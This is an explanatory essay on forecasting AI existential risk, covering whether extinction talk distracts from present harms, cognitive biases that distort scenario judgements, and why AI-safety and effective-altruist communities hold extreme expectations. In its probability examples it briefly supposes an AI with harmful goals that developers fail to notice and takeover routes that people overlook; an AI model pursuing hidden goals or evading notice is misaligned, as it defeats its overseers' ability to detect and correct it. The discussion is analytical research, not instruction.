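Many critics object more to the attention that extreme scenarios get than to the probabilities assigned to them. They worry that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from biased software, misinformation and lost privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today.

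*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the critics' charge into four claims: that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to steer legislation that way too. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the fear. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

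Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

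The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause them. People rated present harms as more likely than extinction whatever they had read.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

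This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't immediately make people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reading such headlines every day for years. Rating scales also let people report being very worried about every danger, because a high score for one doesn't limit the score for another. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that people who discuss distant dangers don't automatically become less alert to current ones.

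Research money and legislative time are limited, and the experiments did not test competition for either. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that papers at major AI conferences about problems such as bias outnumber those about catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. In 2024 Microsoft reported having more than 400 people working on responsible AI, while the project, extrapolating from 2022, estimates that all companies together employed about 125 researchers on preventing AI from pursuing unintended goals. The project also says that most American state bills on AI concern matters such as privacy and child pornography, and that no bill aimed at catastrophic misalignment had become law at the time of writing.

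If these figures are roughly right, extreme risks had not taken over research or lawmaking. But the figures can't show what would have happened if extreme risks had received less attention. Work on present harms might have grown even faster without competition from work on extreme risks, or general alarm about AI might have brought in money for both.

Talk of extinction may also attract less public attention than its critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and communications, report that campaigns centred on extinction have not led to sustained public action and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

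Price asks why regulators should have to choose between the two kinds of risk, since they will need to deal with both. This argument is persuasive for a law on incident reporting or whistleblowers, which covers a biased hiring tool as well as a dangerous new model. It is less persuasive for a funder deciding between a study of hiring software and a study of superintelligence.

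## How scenarios and long arguments distort judgement

Reading or writing about an extreme future can make it seem more likely, even without new evidence. Psychologists have studied the errors behind this since the 1970s, mostly by asking people about elections, illnesses and wars. The same errors can make a modest future seem more certain than it is, since a forecast that little will change can also include vivid details and a long list of reasons.

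Findings in psychology often fail when other researchers repeat the experiment. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers retested 274 published claims and got the original result for 151 (55%). So it matters how well each effect has been replicated.

### Vivid detail

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. The other group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

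Those averages can't both be right. Every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension, so for any two events $A$ and $B$

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Judging the combination to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought the invasion gave the forecasters a believable cause for a suspension. People naturally ask how likely a suspension would be after an invasion, and their high answer raises their estimate for both events together.

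However, each forecaster saw only one version. Some people in the first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case their group's estimate was the one that needed correcting. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. A detailed scenario can therefore draw attention to a neglected cause, but it can also make its own exact sequence of events seem too likely.

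The conjunction fallacy has held up for some stories but not others. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, gave 1,032 people two character sketches from earlier research. One was of Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. On average, one group estimated that about 10 of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, while a separate group estimated that about 19 are both bank tellers and feminists. The error disappeared with the other sketch, of James, who grew up in a bohemian family. The average estimates were 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans who are also artists.

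One group of people could estimate how likely AI is to cause a million deaths by 2040, and another how likely terrorists are to use a downloadable model to design a virus that causes a million deaths by then. The virus story covers far fewer futures, but having a culprit and a method can make it more believable. Added detail can also make a modest forecast more believable. "Investors lose faith in AI, companies stop building data centres, and American growth stays below 3% until 2040" may sound likelier than "American growth stays below 3% until 2040". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* recommends that readers count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

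Fear may distort judgement further. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper on security planning for AI, warn that people who read a frightening scenario tend to confuse what is possible with what is probable. They also think a memorable story can distract people from more likely dangers. Their example is an AI that destroys humanity while trying to make as many paperclips as it can, which they consider much less plausible than an AI that deliberately seizes power.

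### Picturing an outcome

Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain how the imagined result came about, but this made no further difference.

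A second experiment, with 93 students, gave a less clear result. Students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Carroll's explanation was the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In the best-known demonstration, from *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), people wrongly think that certain letters appear more often at the start of English words than in third place, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The effect was clear in a 2016 repeat of that test with about 2,900 people. This supports Carroll's explanation, but guessing how common letters are is very different from forecasting an election.

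There is also evidence that vividness matters less than psychologists once thought. The Technical University of Munich reports that its researchers found that deaths among people someone knows affect that person's judgement of how common different causes of death are more than media coverage does (TUM, 2024). Many had believed that people misjudge these causes mainly because the media report so many murders and accidents. By analogy, a colleague who loses work to AI might change someone's expectations more than a film about robots would.

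Readers of a long scenario such as *AI 2027* spend an hour or more picturing its committee meetings and leaked memos, so Carroll's result gives some reason to expect that they will then think the outcome more likely. But they also have a lifetime of practice in picturing a year much like the last one. If ease of imagining raises estimates of likelihood, it also raises them for ordinary futures, even without a written scenario.

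Repeatedly picturing one danger can also affect policy. Montgomery and Nelson cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who pointed out that 90% of RAND's nuclear-war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged governments to keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely.

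### Listing the ways something could happen

A forecaster will probably give AI a higher chance of killing a tenth of humanity if the question lists engineered diseases, attacks on power grids, accidental war and loss of control before adding "or in any other way". The list doesn't change the event being forecast. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events. "Unpacking" a description into specific possibilities makes the event seem more likely, and unpacking the alternatives makes it seem less likely. A list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make the ones they already knew more prominent.

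Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" 69% together. The two figures should have been equal, because "none of the above" on the shorter list included the three extra diagnoses. The doctors gave gastroenteritis a 31% chance with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

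In another test, 52 expert physicians considered a man who had had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of only one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

When there were only two possible outcomes, dying in hospital or surviving the stay, medical students' average estimates added up to 99%, close to the correct total of 100%. So people exaggerate the likelihood of a specific possibility when several alternatives are left unnamed, rather than exaggerating whatever a question asks about. If a journalist asked one expert how likely an AI catastrophe is, another how likely explosive growth is, and a third how likely a collapse in AI investment is, all three estimates could be too high.

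People also tend to underestimate causes that a list leaves out. In an early experiment, researchers showed experienced mechanics a fault tree, which is a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, for a car that would not start. For one group, they removed three of the tree's seven main branches. Those mechanics should have added the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", but they added only part of it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found the same effect. A list of known AI dangers may therefore lead readers to underestimate unlisted dangers, and a list of known obstacles to AI may do the same for unlisted obstacles.

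*From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) calls the unpacking effect robust, but it has exceptions. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples of an event didn't change people's estimates of its probability, and that listing unusual ones lowered them. In related research, students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from "a natural cause". So a warning about AI that lists only unusual dangers could make readers less worried.

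Putting a probability beside each item can reverse the effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read that seven kinds of flea could transmit it, and others read the chance for each kind, about 8%. People who saw the small numbers judged infection less likely, although they had also read the total. This result appeared across 13 experiments, nearly all preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plans in advance. Writers can therefore make the same AI risk seem larger by listing its causes, or smaller by giving each cause its own low probability.

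It is less clear how much this affects what people do. In the 2026 travel study, unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon emissions but had no direct effect on whether they would switch to a different way of travelling. But when Redelmeier and colleagues mentioned several serious illnesses alongside sinusitis, the share of medical students who recommended a brain scan rose from 20% to 32%.

The way a survey question divides up the future also affects the answers, because people tend to start by dividing probability evenly among the options in front of them. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) found this effect, and *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) mostly confirmed it with 603 Americans, though some of the effects were weaker. Karger and colleagues offered economists slow, moderate and rapid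 AI progress, and the economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average. If the survey had split that scenario into "rapid" and "extremely rapid", the two together would probably have received more than 14%. Splitting the slow scenario instead would probably have raised the total probability given to slow progress.

### Long chains and alternative routes

An argument with six steps, each 80% likely, can feel about 80% convincing. If the conclusion needs all six, its probability is much lower:

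$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

People often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found that as people became more familiar with the individual events, their estimates followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 30% chance of becoming far more capable than people by 2040, but a 70% chance if it first automates AI research. If an argument's first step is that AI automates AI research, the next step should use 70%, because using 30% would count the doubt about automation twice.

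The opposite error is to split one route to an outcome into many steps and forget the other routes. Project Cyclops, a NASA study of how to search for alien civilisations, warns about this. The more closely scientists examine how technological life developed on Earth, the more steps they find, and multiplying the probabilities of those steps makes life elsewhere seem almost impossible. But evolution could have reached a similar result in other ways. Multiplying probabilities like this would also imply that nobody exists, because each person's ancestors were so unlikely to meet.

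Enough detail can make any event look improbable, including one that has already happened. In 2015, there was only a tiny chance that a newly founded non-profit called OpenAI would release a chatbot in November 2022 and attract 100 million users within two months. It was far more likely that some organisation would release a hugely popular chatbot within ten years.

If any one of ten independent routes would lead to an outcome, and each has a 5% chance, the outcome is fairly likely:

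$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Both calculations depend on how the events are connected. The table shows how much the answers can change while the individual probabilities stay the same.

| Connection between the events | Six steps at 80%, all needed | Ten routes at 5%, any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 26% | 40% |
| As much overlap as possible | 80% | 5% |
| As little overlap as possible | 0% | 50% |

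A reader of Nuño Sempere's essay on high estimates of AI risk, discussed below, pointed out that the ways for AI to take over are probably not independent. Many of them might require the same things, such as a well-equipped laboratory, a power supply or people who fail to notice what the AI is doing, so one obstacle could defeat many plans. People would also have many ways to defend themselves.

An event is a necessary step if the outcome couldn't happen without it, and its probability then belongs in the multiplication. If the outcome could still happen some other way, the event is only one route to it.

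Most AI forecasts need both calculations. For example, a catastrophe might require AI far more capable than people (50% likely) with harmful goals that developers fail to notice (40% likely if such AI exists). The AI could then cause the catastrophe by any of four independent methods, each with a 20% chance of working. The probability that at least one works is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.59, or about 12%. Assuming that all four methods had to work would give 0.03%, and leaving out the two necessary conditions would give 59%.

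Sempere, a forecaster, describes a dispute of this kind. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith broke AI catastrophe into a series of steps, and this method tended to give lower estimates than direct judgement. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, argued that such methods are biased towards low numbers. Sempere thought people around him had accepted this too quickly, and that the estimates might be lower because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong. Neither explanation is right for every forecast, so each needs the test above.

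That test suggests a difference between economic and catastrophic forecasts. Most of the conditions for explosive growth are necessary, so the failure of any one of these might keep growth ordinary. Catastrophes can often happen in more ways, including ways that don't depend on explosive growth, so someone who doubts explosive growth can consistently worry about disaster.

### One-sided arguments

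Someone can reason well about every argument they hear and still reach the wrong conclusion if they hear too many from one side. Sempere thinks this is a problem in how people judge AI risk. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing reasons for concern, but no comparable group has put as much effort into finding reasons against it. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else.

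Suppose there are ten equally strong arguments on each side, but people have found nine for the radical view and only three for the modest one. If each argument doubles the odds of the view it supports, the six extra arguments multiply the odds of the radical view by $2^6$, or 64. If people had found all twenty, the odds wouldn't have changed.

One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this with Christian apologetics, where far more people work full-time defending the faith than refuting it. The forecaster acknowledged that defenders of evolution, who are right, have built up similar collections of arguments against creationism. So a one-sided supply of arguments makes their apparent balance less reliable, but it isn't a reason to think the conclusion is false.

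A reader replied that critics have also made plenty of effort, although their arguments tend to be shallower, and that the debate is now old enough for most of the important considerations to have come up. This is a good answer if critics have examined the strongest arguments carefully. It is less good if most of them have only written a quick rebuttal. The imbalance can also favour modest expectations. A student who learns about AI only from economists who study slow diffusion will hear many well-developed reasons for delay and may hear little about machines that do research. (Communities can also put pressure on their members to agree, which is a separate problem.)

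The AI researcher Katja Grace has described another possible bias in thinking about AI risk, in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". In Grace's examples, people assume that any feedback loop is enormously strong, and call a regulation worthless if it wouldn't stop every dangerous project. She added that this diagnosis might well be unfair.

The claim that AI will improve AI doesn't by itself show that there will be an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on how large each improvement is compared with the last. Suppose a research improvement makes AI 10% better, and each improvement leads to another that is half as large. The gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20 percentage points, so the feedback loop doubles the original gain and then fades. If each improvement were nine-tenths as large as the one before, the total would be 100 points.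 The total has no limit only if the improvements don't shrink quickly enough, for example if each is as large as the last.

People who expect modest effects can make the opposite mistake by treating every obstacle as insurmountable. Regulation slows the use of AI in hospitals, but a two-year delay has very different consequences from a twenty-year delay.

Many arguments also leave out premises. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, with at least two of them reading each paper. Almost none discussed the material, economic or institutional conditions that the feared AI would need, such as chips, investment, server farms and a favourable political climate. Many assumed capability would keep rising and defined AGI poorly. One of the few exceptions was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that limits on resources and physics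 would slow any self-improving AI.

These findings may not apply to AI scenarios in general, because Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and acknowledge that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominate the debate. The forecasting models behind *AI 2027* and Epoch AI's GATE, for example, do include computing power. Bareis and colleagues also argue for moving attention away from worst cases, so they were not neutral readers.

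Leaving out premises can make an argument look much more probable than it is. Three stated premises at 90% each give a combined probability of 73%. If the argument also relies on three unstated premises at 80% each, the probability that all six are true is 37%. A forecast that economic growth will stay near 2% until 2060 also has premises, including that AI won't take over most research by then. Its author should have to list them too.

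### Errors that favour modest expectations

People sometimes reject an AI scenario because it sounds like science fiction. The resemblance is weak evidence against the scenario, because film-makers choose ideas for their drama, whether or not they are feasible. It is reasonable to ask for better evidence than a film, but not to treat the probability as zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies received warnings that someone might use aircraft as weapons. Montgomery and Nelson explain that the agencies did not act because they found the plot highly unlikely, and see this as an example of people rounding small probabilities down to zero.

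One of Montgomery and Nelson's own rules could lead to a similar error. They advise scenario writers to change as little about the future as possible, and they object to predictions that rely on machine-learning methods that don't exist yet. The rule excludes a lot of fantasy, but in 2020 it could also have excluded a story in which AI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level by 2025, as systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did. One surprising success doesn't make other science-fiction ideas likely, but forecasts of a fast-moving technology have to allow for inventions.

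Another error is to stay too close to the status quo. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number and adjust it too little. This year's economic growth rate is a good starting point for forecasting next year's, but a question about a very different world may require a much larger adjustment. When the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey assumed rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast rose by only one percentage point. They may have anchored to the past growth rates the survey showed them, or they may have had good reasons to expect bottlenecks. Hiding the past rates from half of the respondents could help researchers distinguish between these explanations.

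People can also anchor on what AI does today. The reader who replied to Sempere on one-sided arguments complained that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 people dismissed worries about future AI because the AI of the time was harmless. Extreme scenarios can become anchors too. Someone who has just read about superintelligence in 2027 may consider 2032 a cautious estimate. Montgomery and Nelson think this kind of anchoring is most likely when planners rely on a single scenario.

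Choosing a convenient comparison is harder to notice because it looks like careful use of evidence. AI resembles electricity in some ways and mobile phones in others. In OECD economists' projections for the United States and Britain, comparing AI to mobile phones instead of electricity more than triples its projected contribution to productivity growth.

The length of the historical record can matter even more. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has not occurred in $n$ years, the rule gives the chance that it will occur at least once in the next $m$ years as

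$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

The world economy has never grown by more than 15% in a year. Someone who estimates the chance of this happening by 2100 only from the number of years without it gets 33% by counting the past 150 years and 0.7% by counting the past 10,000. The median superforecaster's 2.5% and the median AI expert's 25% both lie between these figures, so a person could get either forecast by choosing a suitable starting date. This method also ignores everything known about how growth works, including how much it sped up after farming and industry arrived.

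It is safer to choose comparisons before seeing what they imply, and to report several. The choice hardly matters when they give similar answers, but here the answers differ by a factor of 45, so history alone can't settle the question.

### Remedies

One of the best-supported remedies is to change the form of the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Many gave a higher answer for the second, smaller group, but far fewer did so when the researchers changed the wording.

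| Form of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

A forecaster can do the same with AI by imagining 100 possible futures, then estimating in how many AI can do all office work by 2035, and in how many of those growth exceeds 10%. The method works best when the same person compares the broad event with the narrow one. Chandrashekar and colleagues also asked for numbers out of 100, but each person judged only one description of Linda, and the error remained.

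Another remedy is to describe the alternatives in as much detail as the outcome. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend this to doctors, and in their experiment, naming more diagnoses halved the estimated probability of gastroenteritis. In another study, 32 men with experience of planning searches estimated where a missing person might be. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area thought it more likely that the person was outside it. A forecaster who has listed five ways AI could cause a catastrophe should therefore list five ways the world could avoid one before choosing a number. Estimating the probability of every possible outcome and checking that the total is 100% also helps.

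Listing alternatives doesn't guarantee the right answer, because a long list of weak ones can distort an estimate too. Forecasters can check an estimate by dividing the possible futures in more than one way. If the probability they give to rapid progress changes a lot when they split "slow" into two options, their original number was not very reliable.

Nilsson and colleagues found that experience alone doesn't stop people from overestimating the probability of a chain, so people judging a long argument need to write down the probability of each step and do the arithmetic. This also lets critics challenge specific estimates.

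Other advice is sensible but has less direct evidence behind it. Montgomery and Nelson recommend using several scenarios, involving experts and saying openly which ideas come from fiction, but they warn that people with several scenarios often fixate on one anyway.

Sempere suggests separating the probability an argument gives from the probability that the argument is sound. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, but a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that it is badly flawed and would estimate 10% without it. The reader's overall estimate should be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%, or 59%. If a sceptical argument instead puts the chance at 0.1%, and the reader's other two figures stay the same, the overall estimate should be about 3%, roughly 30 times the argument's figure.

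## Why some communities adopt extreme expectations

People take their expectations from one another as well as from evidence. Radical expectations about AI are common among staff of the leading AI companies, and Anthropic's survey of its own employees is one sign of this. They are also common among some technology investors and in parts of AI safety research, which tries to make advanced AI reliable and controllable. The same is true in the overlapping movements of rationalists, who try to form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions, and effective altruists, who try to use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible.

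A belief can become common in a group because its members know something relevant, or for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. This applies equally to groups that expect little from AI.

### How the ideas travelled

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once shared many of these ideas and now opposes them, traces their history in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* The history begins with the Extropians, a libertarian movement that wanted technology to transform human beings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil both took part. Yudkowsky later founded rationalism, and he, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit. According to Torres, this conference helped DeepMind get its first funding, from Thiel. Nick Bostrom's research institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Dario Amodei was an early effective altruist.

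These links show who knew whom, but not how much any idea influenced anyone. Some of the best-known people who warn about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made their names through mainstream neural network research rather than through these links.

By the 2020s the community had regular ways of recruiting and training people. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on online forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The paper examines four activities that hold the community together: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Members have brought the community's ideas into the technology companies, universities and policy organisations where they now work.

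Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also helped, funding many of the community's projects in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt later that year, but the community carried on. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who worry about existential risk from AI have built their own intellectual ecosystem apart from academia, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

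Leopold Aschenbrenner's career followed much of this path. He worked at the FTX Future Fund and then on safety at OpenAI, published a widely read series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and then started an investment fund that bets on AI.

### People who already agree

A group can hold unusual beliefs even if nobody in it has changed their mind. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 computer scientists think AI is very dangerous. If 20 of those 100 go into AI safety, but only 9 of the other 900 do, then 69% of the people in the field will think AI is very dangerous, compared with 10% of computer scientists.

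In a February 2026 survey, the organisers of a summit on existential risk questioned 59 attendees. The median answers in the published results, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, were a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed, recommended essays by central members of the group, and then reported the answers as the view of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organiser accepted that the event had selected people who worry about extreme risks. But he or she replied that attendees soon determined by vote which essays got the most attention, and that many had probably answered before reading them.

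Selection affects when people in a community expect AGI, as well as how much they fear it. As titotal pointed out in the same discussion, people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of AI safety. Half of the leaders gave a year between 2031 and 2036 for even odds of AI that could do more than 90% of jobs. By another commenter's reading of a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The comparison is rough because full automation is a higher bar and the leaders answered over two years later.

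The leaders agreed much less about risk, with estimates ranging from 5% to 95%. Members of a group that selects for worry can still disagree about how worried to be.

### Following the same few thinkers

Few people have time to build their own forecast of AGI, and it is sensible for the rest to rely on someone who has. But an outsider who judges the evidence by how many people hold a view can then badly overestimate it, because many of those people may be relying on the same few forecasts.

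Suppose AGI will come either soon or late, and both seem equally likely at first. Twenty forecasters each study the question alone, and each study has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. They then announce their conclusions one by one, each after hearing the earlier ones.

1. Maya's study points to "soon", so she says "soon". The odds are now 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1.
2. Tom's study also points to "soon", and he says so. The odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1.
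3. Priya's study points to "late", which cuts the odds to 1.5 to 1. "Soon" is still the better bet, so she says "soon" too.

Priya would have said "soon" whatever her study showed, so the others learn nothing from her announcement. The fourth forecaster is therefore in the same position as Priya, as is everyone after that, so all twenty say "soon". An outsider who took them for independent judges would calculate odds of $1.5^{20}$, or more than 3,000 to 1. But the announcements reflect only Maya's and Tom's evidence, which makes "soon" 69% likely.

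Economists call this an information cascade, and it wastes what the later forecasters know. If all twenty had written down their own conclusions before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be right about 81% of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties.

A cascade this complete is unlikely among real forecasters, because they usually give probabilities and reasons, which let others see some of their evidence. But they do rely on a few people. In October 2022, 91 users of two forums popular with effective altruists and rationalists answered a survey, *Deference on AI timelines*, about whom they followed most on the date of AGI. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

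The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depend on similar assumptions, so these are not three separate opinions. Karnofsky also helped run Open Philanthropy, which meant some users were following people whose organisation might fund them.

Many respondents answered "myself", which suggests more independence, but the survey was open to anyone, and people with their own views may have been keener to take part. One commenter suspected that some respondents liked to think they had a view of their own. Someone who follows a less prominent thinker may also be following Cotra indirectly.

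Members of the community know about this danger and have tried to limit it. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* recommends saying whose forecast one has adopted. In a discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a forecaster said they publish probabilities close to their own view "to avoid deference cascades". Taking other people's views into account would have made their forecast a little later and less certain.

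### Money, status and alarm

People can also gain from reaching particular conclusions. A safety organisation loses its purpose if the danger turns out to be small, and someone who isn't worried about AI is unlikely to win a fellowship for people who are.

Social pressure can have a similar effect without any money. When three people from one forecasting organisation announced an AI start-up, *casebash's Shortform* urged such organisations to be more careful about whom they hire. It accepted that forecasters with different views help to counter bias, but only if the less worried ones don't use what they learn to profit from speeding up AI. An organisation that followed this advice could easily end up with fewer sceptics.

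Critics make the broader accusation that AI companies profit from alarm because a dangerous product sounds powerful. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres argue in a 2024 paper that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". In *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI"*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

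Companies influence the evidence about what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues write that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and answers. Mathematicians who wrote problems for the test learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's performance.

It is less clear that people raise alarm about AI to help sell it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Marc Andreessen, who invests heavily in technology, argues against any slowing of AI, so a financial interest in AI can also lead people to dismiss the danger. A company can still benefit from fears that its staff sincerely hold.

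The summit survey also fits badly with simple self-interest. Asked where the community should spend more, the leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of AI takeover, the problem on which much of the field was built. Only 15% chose technical safety research as a priority for significantly more money. (Some respondents may have thought they had to cut one item in order to raise another.)

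### What insiders know

People close to the technology may expect larger effects because they have better information. Staff at AI companies use models before the public does and can see how much of the company's research AI is doing. Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative data on this are private, but they add that the researchers who report them have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

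Direct experience can also mislead people. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. But the trial still shows that people can misjudge how AI affects their own work, even in a field they know well.

Selection, deference, incentives and better information all make insiders expect more than outsiders do, and they can operate at once. Researchers could separate them by looking for other effects that differ from one explanation to the next.

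| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Ask people for their forecasts before they join and again two years later | Their forecasts were already radical and barely change |
| Deference | Watch what happens when a leading forecaster changes a date without giving new evidence | Followers change their dates too |
| Incentives | Compare staff forecasts before and after they leave, or public answers with anonymous ones | Forecasts become less radical when nothing depends on them |
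| Better information | Ask insiders and outsiders the same questions about the next year | Insiders are more accurate |

To study how joining a community affects people's expectations of AI, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a place in a competitive fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have had similar views when they applied. If the fellows' forecasts became much more radical than the other group's over the next two years, attracting people who already held radical views could not fully explain the community's expectations. Researchers would still have to find out whether the fellows had learned something or merely adopted their colleagues' opinions.

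There is little evidence on accuracy. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the short-term questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but many of the experts specialised in risks other than AI.

### The TESCREAL debate

Gebru and Torres instead attribute extreme expectations mainly to ideology. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance people. Extropians and cosmists hope to fill space with new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and longtermists think our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

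Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas explain why so many people are trying to build AGI. They trace the ideas to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and claim that its racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead, because developers can write safety procedures for those.

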